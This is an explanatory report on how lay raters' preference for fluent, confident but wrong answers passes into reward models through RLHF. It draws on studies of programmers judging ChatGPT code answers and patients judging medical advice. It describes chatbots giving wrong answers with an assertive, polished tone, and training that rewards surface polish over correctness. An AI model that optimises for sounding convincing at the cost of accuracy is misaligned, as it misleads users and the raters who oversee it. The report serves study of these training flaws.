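# Lay preference for fluent, confident but wrong answers, and what it implies for reward models

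## How ratings by non-experts become a reward model

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Many of these people are lay raters, who have no specialist training in the subject of the answers they judge. Studies of programming, medicine and other kinds of advice have found that lay raters sometimes approve or prefer answers that specialists consider wrong or unsafe. A common explanation is that raters who cannot check the content rely on surface features, such as length, grammar, formatting, politeness and assertiveness (how confident an answer sounds, whether or not it is right). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in the data that developers use for this training. Many of the human studies used chatbots from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates may not hold for newer models.

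### One choice and where it goes

Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the remaining items in their original order. One chatbot answer is a single correct line of code, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, with no explanation. The other has a heading, a commented example and a friendly closing line, but it wrongly states that `list(set(items))` is the standard method and has preserved order since version 3.7. That version introduced the guarantee for dictionaries, not sets, which still don't guarantee order.

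The rater in this invented case has written Java for ten years but has never used Python, so they are a lay rater for this question despite being a skilled programmer. The rater tries the polished answer on the list 1, 1, 2, 3, gets back 1, 2, 3, and chooses that answer.

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question a rater chose. For training, the label usually consists of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't show whether the rater made the choice because they understood the code or because they liked the heading.

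Developers often ask several people to rate each pair, which helps more against careless raters than against mistakes that raters share. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset of 40,476 pairs this way. Three to five raters scored each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team then averaged the three scores that agreed most. Suppose five raters scored the Python pair, with the polished answer second, and four gave 2, 2, 2 and 1 while the fifth, who knows Python, gave −3. The procedure would keep the three 2s and drop the only informed score. The NVIDIA project would have had a fair chance of avoiding this, since it required software engineering experience for coding questions and encouraged raters to check facts online. Still, agreement among raters is weak evidence of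 correctness, because averaging reduces random label error, which falls in no particular direction, but leaves systematic label error, which many raters share.

### From labels to a score

The full method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers introduced it in 2017 for games and robotics, as Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts, and later applied it to text summaries and then to general assistants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps:

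1. Raters compare answers that a language model has produced, using criteria such as helpfulness or harm.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, developers combine the judgments, for example by majority.
3. Developers use the combined judgments to train a reward model, a second model that can give any answer a score.
4. They then adjust the language model, by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

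Physically, a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of choices between pairs. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a reward *r* gives

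P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every reward does not change these probabilities. A reward therefore only places an answer relative to others, and there is no score above which an answer counts as true.

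Training teaches the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' recorded choices. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. Suppose the model already ranks the Python pair correctly, with a reward of 1 for the plain answer and 0 for the polished one. It then gives the rater's mistaken choice of the polished answer a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If the rater had chosen the plain answer, the loss would have been 0.31. Training on the mistaken label raises the polished answer's reward and lowers the plain one's. It pushes the rewards in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so the mistaken label pushes them about 2.7 times as hard as a correct label would have.

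One bad label among thousands matters little. The features that chosen answers share matter more, because the reward model must score text that no rater has seen. If chosen answers tend to be correct, it is useful for the model to detect correctness, but headings and a confident tone are far easier to detect if chosen answers tend to have those too. Lambert warns that biases in preference data, such as favoring long answers, pass easily into the final model.

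Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the preference labels. This removes a step in which errors could grow, but the language model is still trained on any label that favours the wrong answer.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Studies of lay raters use different tasks, and "people fall for wrong answers" can describe any of three results. The counts below are invented.

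| Finding | Task | Right answer | Wrong answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preference | 100 lay raters see both answers and choose one | 40 choose it | 60 choose it | 60% of choices favour the wrong answer |
| False acceptance | Lay raters see one answer alone and mark it correct or incorrect; 100 judge each answer | 80 accept it | 45 accept it | False positive rate of 45% |
| Flat scores | 100 lay raters and 100 specialists score each answer from 1 to 5 | 78 lay raters and 90 specialists give 4 or 5 | 75 lay raters and 15 specialists give 4 or 5 | High scores fall by 3 points among lay raters, 75 among specialists |

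Each of the 60 raters who chose the wrong answer adds a preference label that marks it as "chosen". A reward model that fitted these hundred labels exactly would score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher than the correct one, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that difference into a 60% probability of being preferred.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, is harder to convert into a rate of wrong preference labels. In the table, raters accept 45% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one by first judging each independently, at those rates. The rater would accept only the right answer in 44% of cases, only the wrong one in 9%, and both or neither in the other 47%. If the rater chooses at random in that 47%, about a third of all labels favour the wrong answer. If the rater instead always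 chooses the more polished answer there, and that is the wrong one, the share rises to 56%. The same false positive rate is therefore compatible with labels that mostly favour right answers and with labels that mostly favour wrong ones. Real comparisons may also go better than this calculation suggests, because two answers that contradict each other give the rater a reason to check.

False acceptance can still affect a chatbot's training when users don't compare answers. Many chatbot interfaces let users rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down, and Lambert notes that some training methods can use such ratings directly. A thumbs up for a wrong answer is a bad training signal, even though the user hasn't ranked that answer above a correct one.

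When lay raters score right and wrong answers almost equally, the main loss is information. The lay raters in the table still lean very slightly towards the right answer, while the specialists separate the two sharply. Developers can turn scores into preference labels by pairing the highest-rated answer to a question with a lower-rated one. When the scores barely differ, small chance differences decide which answer ranks highest, and many pairs tie. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with an overall score of zero from reward model training. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs may learn little about correctness from such questions, but that does not mean it learns to prefer wrong answers.

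### What the lay ratings are compared with

Each of these measures depends on an expert reference, which is the specialist judgment, test suite or answer key used to decide which answer is wrong. The choice of reference affects the result. Running code against tests is quick and leaves little to opinion, but a test catches only the faults it covers. The faulty Python method passes a test on the list 1, 1, 2, 3 but would normally fail one on 3, 1, 2, because it returns the numbers in a different order. Answer keys work for exam questions and other problems with a settled solution. Medical or legal advice rarely comes with a key, so studies of it tend to rely on ratings by specialists, who may disagree with each other and can be wrong.

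Expertise is also specific to a topic. The Java programmer above becomes a lay rater when the next question is about tax. When recruiting, Wang and colleagues therefore required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for questions not in English.

Coyne argues that raters usually need some credentials to supply evidence about a factual matter, but not to help represent a community's views. A lay rater who prefers the polished Python answer for its friendly tone is expressing a preference about tone, and developers make an error if they treat that label as evidence that the code works. Even when a rater correctly picks the better answer, it may still be wrong. Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

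### Who supplies the labels now

Concerns about lay raters matter most where they still supply the labels. Early public datasets relied on crowd labels, which are preference labels or scores from many paid or volunteer raters not chosen for their knowledge of the subject. By 2025 and 2026, labels came from a more mixed set of sources.

Anthropic still uses workers from data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing," according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* states that human reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Lay raters are most likely to struggle with accuracy. Google also uses human-preference data in the later stages of training, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*,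 and Google (2026) still listed it in a training summary from July.

Users also supply training data. The Gemini model card lists their interactions with the model as a source, though this does not establish that their votes train a reward model. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Anthropic as saying that its data sources for the Claude 4 models include data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. Anthropic did not disclose its main vendors or its instructions to raters.

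Contracted specialists label harder material. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data even though they had the strongest models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to NVIDIA's own dataset. General questions, which could easily include health or legal ones, made up 46% of the pairs, and the project set no special entry requirement for the people labeling them.

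AI models now produce a large share of preference labels, mainly because they are cheap. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human preference at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI judgment. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human raters verified a small "gold" set under strict rules, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. Other AI models then judged more pairs, using these human labels as examples, and automatic filtering expanded the collection to 26 million pairs. Because the few human judgments guide the rest, a mistake that the human raters share could spread well beyond the pairs they saw.

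Researchers disagree about how much human labels suffer from shared mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is biased but has little noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic, directional inconsistency among human raters in two RLHF datasets, although part of their evidence concerns ratings of harm, where the right answer is less clear than in a coding question. Developers have published little data that would help settle the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between raters in their methods sections.

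For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward a model when its answer matches a known solution or passes tests, so that part of the training doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Preference labels remain important where no automatic check exists, which includes much of the advice people ask chatbots for. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders know even less about how many human labels come from people who could have checked the answer.

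## Programmers rating chatbot answers to Stack Overflow questions

Raters should do well on programming questions, because they can often run the code or look up the documentation. The best-known study of how well they do comes from Purdue University. It used questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and the person who asked can accept one answer. The site had banned ChatGPT's answers six days after the chatbot's release in November 2022, citing their low quality. The Purdue team released a preprint in 2023 and presented the final paper in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The chatbot answers in the study came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

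The researchers first checked 517 ChatGPT answers themselves, which produced the widely quoted error rate of 52%. They then asked 12 programmers to compare a few of those answers with human ones, and all of the study's findings about human preference come from this much smaller part.

### Errors in ChatGPT's answers

The team gave ChatGPT each question as originally posted, took the first reply and labelled it by hand. They judged 248 answers (48%) correct and found incorrect information in the other 52%. (The paper lists 259 answers in the second group, which seems to be a typo for 269.) They counted misused terminology as incorrect information, as well as code that failed.

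| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | A user asks how to use public and private access modifiers, and ChatGPT explains the benefits of encapsulation |
| Factual | 36% | ChatGPT recommends a function that doesn't solve the problem, or gives a link that doesn't exist |
| Code | 28% | The example doesn't run or gives the wrong output |
| Terminology | 12% | ChatGPT uses a correct term for the wrong thing |

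The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several kinds of error. Among the code errors, 48% involved wrong logic and 39% involved misuse of a library or function. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer would flag at once. Running the code would therefore have exposed only some of the mistakes. An answer with a conceptual error can include code that works but solves a different problem.

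ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to unpopular questions and 45% of its answers to popular ones. It also did worse on questions posted after its release. The type of question (debugging, how-to or conceptual) made no significant difference to correctness.

The answers still looked thorough. The team rated 65% of them comprehensive and 77% verbose, often because they repeated themselves or restated the question. The chatbot's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 214 for the human answers.

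The team also compared the language of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers, using a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. ChatGPT scored 21% higher on analytical language and 13% higher on "clout", a measure of confident or influential expression. It used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but no more words of certainty, such as "always". Its assertiveness seems to have come more from leaving out hedges than from claiming certainty, although the researchers noticed phrases like "this will certainly fix it". A separate program classed 85% of ChatGPT's answers as positive in tone, compared with 73% of human answers. These figures combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether ChatGPT sounded more confident when it was wrong.

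### Twelve programmers and 56 comparisons

For the second part, the team recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer by word of mouth. The team selected eight questions from the labelled set, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly and three correctly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted Stack Overflow answer in random order and similar formatting. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and chose the one they preferred. They then guessed which answer a machine had written and said which one, if either, was incorrect.

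Participants had 20 minutes and could skip unfamiliar topics. The researchers encouraged them to check the answers with Google, tutorials and documentation, but not with Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Most didn't finish. They completed about five questions each on average, which produced 56 rated pairs.

| Measure | Stack Overflow | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences | 65.18% | 34.82% |
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
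| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for comprehensiveness. Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were wrong. Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

The 77% figure sounds worse than it is, because the team deliberately chose questions that ChatGPT mostly got wrong. A person who picked ChatGPT's answers at random would have picked a wrong one 62.5% of the time. Participants preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons (34.82% × 77.27%), or 15 of the 56.

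The rate at which participants preferred ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong would be more useful for predicting preference labels. If participants rated all eight questions equally often, 35 of the pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer and 21 a right one, and participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 43% of the time when it was wrong and about 21% of the time when it was right.

The sample is far too small to show that programmers liked ChatGPT's answers twice as much when they were wrong, although the estimates differ by that much. Even if every rating were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 28% to 59% for wrong answers and from about 9% to 42% for right ones. In fact, the ratings came from only 12 people, and only three questions had a correct ChatGPT answer, so one unusual question could change the estimate for right answers a lot.

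The assumption that each question received the same number of ratings is also doubtful, because everyone saw the questions in the same order and the early ones probably received more. If the questions with wrong answers supplied 77% of the pairs instead of 62.5%, both preference rates would be 35%. The published percentages don't fit 56 pairs either. A share of 34.82% would be 19.5 choices, and no whole number of choices out of 56 or fewer gives 39.34%. Some of the figures may be averages across participants.

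### Whether the participants were lay raters

Eight participants in this study called themselves proficient programmers, three competent and only one a beginner, yet people often cite it as evidence that non-experts fall for well-written but wrong answers. The participants made many individual mistakes, but as a group they preferred the human answers and rated them as much more correct. Even by the 43% estimate, they would have chosen against ChatGPT in most cases where it was wrong.

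Some participants were presumably still lay raters on particular questions. Participants rated their own expertise in each question's topic beforehand, and the team found no significant relation between that rating and missed errors. With so few ratings, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit from expertise. The study offers no statistical evidence that a lack of knowledge caused participants to miss errors, although six of the 12 gave that as a reason.

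Participants also correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mainly from its language, formatting and length, so distrust of chatbots could have raised the preference for Stack Overflow. The questionnaire asked which answer was incorrect, and people who expect an error probably look harder for one than a hurried user does.

The follow-up interviews are the main evidence about why participants chose as they did. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a reason for their preferences, and eight named qualities such as conciseness and comprehensiveness. Six mentioned language style; four of them liked ChatGPT's structured, polite prose, and two preferred the casual tone of Stack Overflow. One participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Seven said they had missed errors because the explanations seemed logical, complete and easy to read.

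Ten participants said they looked for flaws by reading through the answer, and seven said they searched online for unfamiliar terms and concepts. The researchers observed that participants caught obvious errors but often missed or underestimated those they could confirm only by running code or reading documentation. Two participants preferred an answer that contained an obvious error and marked that answer as correct.

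The team concluded that polite language and a textbook style make wrong answers seem right. That fits what participants said, but people don't always know why they made a choice. The paired answers also differed in content, length and tone at once, so separating those causes takes experiments that change only how an answer sounds.

Early press reports exaggerated the result. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's Odds of Getting Code Questions Correct* quoted The Register's statement that the bot was "convincing enough to fool a third of participants". Tech Monitor's *ChatGPT wrong over half the time on software questions* reported that 34% of users preferred ChatGPT's answers. Both treated a share of comparisons as a share of people; a third of the participants would have been four people. Nearly a quarter of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were correct, so participants were not fooled every time they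 preferred one.

### Other tests of programmers' approval

Another 2023 study of the same model, *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* by Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, found the opposite preference. Thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers without knowing their source, and preferred ChatGPT's answer to Stack Overflow's in 203 of 300 ratings (68%). The researchers also judged ChatGPT's answer better on 97 of 130 questions.

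The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement with the Purdue study. Kabir and colleagues used questions that real software projects had cited in their code. These are probably better known than average, and the Purdue team found fewer errors on popular questions. The Purdue team had also picked mostly questions that ChatGPT got wrong. The 68% isn't good evidence that the developers chose correct answers, because the researchers assessed answers on relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and ease of reuse, but not separately on correctness. When Kabir and colleagues asked ChatGPT to modify real Java files, it succeeded in only 22 of 48 tasks.

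Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured false acceptance more directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds, in this case whether a function has returned a valid result. Each participant judged whether AI-written assertions correctly described the behaviour of ten short functions.

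Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 51%. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

One function returned the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Its faulty assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it required two 1s, although the function correctly returned one. Only 10% of participants spotted the fault, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. For another function, 82% rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the right one. So although programmers leaned towards approval overall, they did not simply approve everything.

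Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Some assertions came with an English comment, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. When a comment left out a condition, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. This test is larger and better controlled than Purdue's, but it is narrow. Kaufman and Murali chose functions for which an AI model had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and participants judged each assertion alone instead of comparing two.

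Comments can also influence whether programmers use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments, then measured how closely the code they submitted resembled the AI's. The comments made a significant difference regardless of the programmers' expertise. However, this result concerns adoption, and a programmer may copy code without being sure it is right.

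People who know a project well seem harder to satisfy. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed automated tests.

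METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers approved a failing patch for only one. That rate is much lower than the 51% for assertions, but the sample is small and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. METR counted the one approved patch as wrongly failed by the tests.

Neither kind of reference is perfect. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and some of their objections were about style rather than function. Tests can miss faults, but they can also reject valid code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests can be too strict because developers write them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. A programmer who approves code that fails such a test may be right.

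Letting raters run the code should help them notice faults that appear when it runs. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a public website that runs programs written by two anonymous models before the user votes. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery both looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working, attractive page. The site collected more than 4,700 votes in conversations where the code had run. Zhuo and colleagues argue that running the code makes preferences more reliable, although the votes alone don't show how many people would have chosen differently if they had only read it. A single run can also miss faults, as it did for the Java programmer.

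### How far the GPT-3.5 results carry over

The 52% error rate is for GPT-3.5 and is plainly no guide to current models. In a small check by the Purdue team, GPT-4 correctly answered six of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The check included only GPT-3.5's failures, so it doesn't give an overall error rate for GPT-4. Much larger improvements followed. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared AI-written versions of standard utility programs with the latest human-written ones under fuzz testing, which feeds programs random input to make them fail. The AI-written versions were typically as reliable, and often more so, though fuzz testing mostly finds crashes and hangs, so a program can pass and still give wrong results.

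Programmers have fewer chances to prefer a wrong chatbot answer when the chatbot makes fewer errors. Suppose they prefer a wrong chatbot answer to a correct human one 43% of the time. If 52% of chatbot answers contained errors, programmers would favour a wrong one in about 22% of comparisons. If only 5% contained errors, the share would be about 2%.

That calculation assumes that errors stay equally easy to spot, which is uncertain. Better models may eliminate the obvious mistakes first and leave those that take documentation or careful testing to find, which the Purdue participants tended to miss. The share of errors that raters miss could then rise even as the total number of bad labels falls. Kaufman and Murali's later experiment doesn't settle this, because its assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

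The Purdue comparison also differs from the usual one in RLHF because it set a chatbot's long, formal answer against a shorter, more casual human one. Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers from language models, which may be equally polished. The answers would then differ less in style, and both could contain the same mistake. Experiments in which programmers judge a model's code before and after RLHF come closer to measuring the effect on training.

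## Patients and the public rating medical answers, compared with physicians

A patient can test medical advice only by following it, whereas a programmer who doubts an answer can often run the code. Lay raters should therefore find wrong answers harder to notice in medicine than in programming. Several research teams have looked into this by showing the same answers to lay people and physicians. Most of them compared a chatbot with doctors who reply in writing to patients' messages, often on public websites, so the results don't show how a chatbot compares with a doctor who has just examined the patient.

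### Answers that physicians graded as less accurate

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people notice when medical answers are less accurate. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer members' questions, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer, and the team used the grades to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

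The team then recruited lay people online for three experiments. Each person saw ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

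| Lay rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. On the same measures, the low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from either. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

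The low-accuracy answers scored slightly below the high-accuracy ones on every row, so the scores are nearly flat and don't show a preference for the less accurate answers. With only 30 answers of each kind, the study could easily have missed a modest real difference. Suppose a rater compared one AI answer of each kind and accepted them independently, at the rates of 95% for the high-accuracy answer and 87% for the low-accuracy one. The rater would accept both or reject both about 83% of the time. If the rater chose at random in those cases, 54% of the preference labels would favour the more accurate answer, and a reward model would learn very little about medical accuracy from them.

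The 87% is not quite a false positive rate, because a "low-accuracy" answer did not have to be wrong. The physicians could answer "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1) when asked whether all the information was accurate. "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. The team counted any total of 9 or less as low accuracy, so an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" would qualify even though no physician had found anything inaccurate in it. The team also describes some of the advice as potentially harmful, but the physicians graded only accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer was, not harm.

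The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and their grades for the AI answers were significantly lower on all three measures. Six other physicians graded a mixture of both without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the graders distrusted AI. When they didn't know the source, neither lay people nor physicians rated the doctors' answers above the AI's, so the two groups disagreed less than the paper's title suggests.

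Length can't explain why the AI answers did well, because they were no longer than the doctors' replies. High-accuracy AI answers averaged 44 words and low-accuracy ones 40, against 47 for the doctors. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand (4.58 and 4.48, against 3.97 for the doctors), and the quality of the doctors' writing may be one reason. In one published example, a doctor's advice on taping fingers for American football contains several typing errors and hard-to-follow sentences, while GPT-3's version has neither. A standard readability formula found no significant difference between the groups, but such formulas use word and syllable counts and don't detect typing errors.

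Fluent answers aren't always assertive, however. One HealthTap member asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 sounded much less sure, replying in a single sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

In the third experiment, the team told 100 people at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People who believed a doctor had written the high-accuracy AI answers rated them 4.55 for trust, compared with 4.10 among people who knew an AI had written them. The label did not significantly change trust in the low-accuracy AI answers. Participants may have sensed some difference in quality after all, but this single result could also be due to chance.

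Lay people can judge medical answers much better when the errors are clearer. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), 115 people judged chatbot advice about common problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. Between 62% and 87% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, depending on the case. Only 27% said the same of inaccurate advice about chest pain, and 22% of inaccurate advice about a rash. In another case, 76.5% rejected the inaccurate advice.

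These false positive rates are far below 87%. For chest pain, 79% of participants accepted one of the accurate answers and 27% accepted the inaccurate one. The same calculation as before gives labels that favour the accurate answer 76% of the time, instead of 54%. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. These participants were asked whether the advice was accurate and could answer neutrally, while Shekar and colleagues asked whether a response was "valid", yes or no. The advice also differed, and some of the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers may have been debatable rather than wrong.

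### Advice that specialists considered potentially harmful

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann et al., 2024) compared how patients and specialists rated medical advice. The researchers randomly selected 100 questions, 20 from each of five fields, from a German website where specialists answer patients. In August 2023 they put the same questions to GPT-4 and told it to write as if it were a physician.

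The team recruited 64 patients from a hospital and medical practices. The patients rated both answers to each question without knowing the source, and each answer received about 20 ratings. Fifteen specialists, three from each field, rated the answers in their own field.

| Rating | GPT-4 | Website's doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: empathetic or friendly (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 2.70 |
| Patients: would have helped (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 2.98 |
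| Specialists: empathetic or friendly (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 3.07 |
| Specialists: correct (1 to 5) | 4.51 | 3.55 |
| Specialists: potentially harmful | about 5% | 16.6% |

Patients and specialists both favoured GPT-4, and the specialists also found its answers more correct and less often dangerous. If developers had turned the patients' ratings into preference labels, most specialists would probably have approved of the result.

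Of GPT-4's 100 answers, 16 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. The specialists rated these 16 as less correct than the rest (3.84 against 4.62) and less useful (3.93 against 4.59), but patients rated them just as empathetic and useful as the others. Most objections were that the answer recommended too much or too little treatment or testing, or told the patient too little. Some of the dangers were hard for a lay reader to see. A reader could spot one only by knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

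Armbruster and colleagues concluded that patients can't recognise dangerous advice, but they never asked patients whether an answer was correct or harmful. A patient might reasonably say that an answer would have helped while still having doubts about it. The best evidence that the two groups judge answers differently comes from their ratings of usefulness, where specialists gave the flagged answers lower ratings but patients didn't. However, only the specialists also had to say whether each answer was harmful, which may have made them look harder for faults.

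The specialists didn't agree on what was dangerous either. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three raised a flag, so the other two also missed the danger, if there was one. The specialists made 300 judgments of GPT-4's answers and raised 17 flags. If they had distributed those flags at random, about 15 answers would have had one flag and about one would have had two or more, which matches the actual counts. The flags are therefore a weak expert reference, although so few flags don't prove that the objections were arbitrary, and a lone specialist may be the only one who knows the relevant fact.

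The lower correctness scores could also come mainly from the specialist who objected. If the other two gave a flagged answer 4.62, the average for unflagged answers, the objector would have had to give about 2.3 to produce the flagged answers' mean of 3.84. That mean is still close to 4 ("mostly correct") and above the website doctors' average of 3.55. So when a patient preferred a flagged GPT-4 answer to a doctor's reply, a specialist might often have agreed. Armbruster and colleagues compared the flagged answers with other GPT-4 answers, not with the doctors' replies to the same questions, so their results don't show whether this was the case.

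A small study of newer models also compared lay trust with physicians' views of harm. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) mostly examined whether chatbots' explanations reflect how they reach their answers, but in one experiment ten lay people and five physicians rated three chatbots' answers to 30 posts on a Reddit medical forum. Everyone rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old, and nearly all were in or had completed higher education.

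| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
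| Correlation of lay trust with physicians' accuracy rating | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of lay trust with physicians' harm rating | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

Physicians rated the best model as clearly more accurate than the worst, but lay people's trust barely differed between the two. Lay people did notice that ChatGPT's answers gave clearer steps to take, and they ranked the three models on this measure in the same order as physicians ranked them on accuracy. They ranked the models in the reverse order on ease of understanding. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (correlation −0.37). Preference labels that reward easy reading could therefore favor less accurate answers in some cases.

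The correlations in the last two rows compare answers from the same model. Lay trust rose with accuracy for Gemini but had no clear relation to accuracy for ChatGPT or Claude, and it was not significantly related to harm for any model. With 30 answers per model, a correlation must reach about 0.36 in either direction to be significant, so the −0.34 for ChatGPT narrowly missed.

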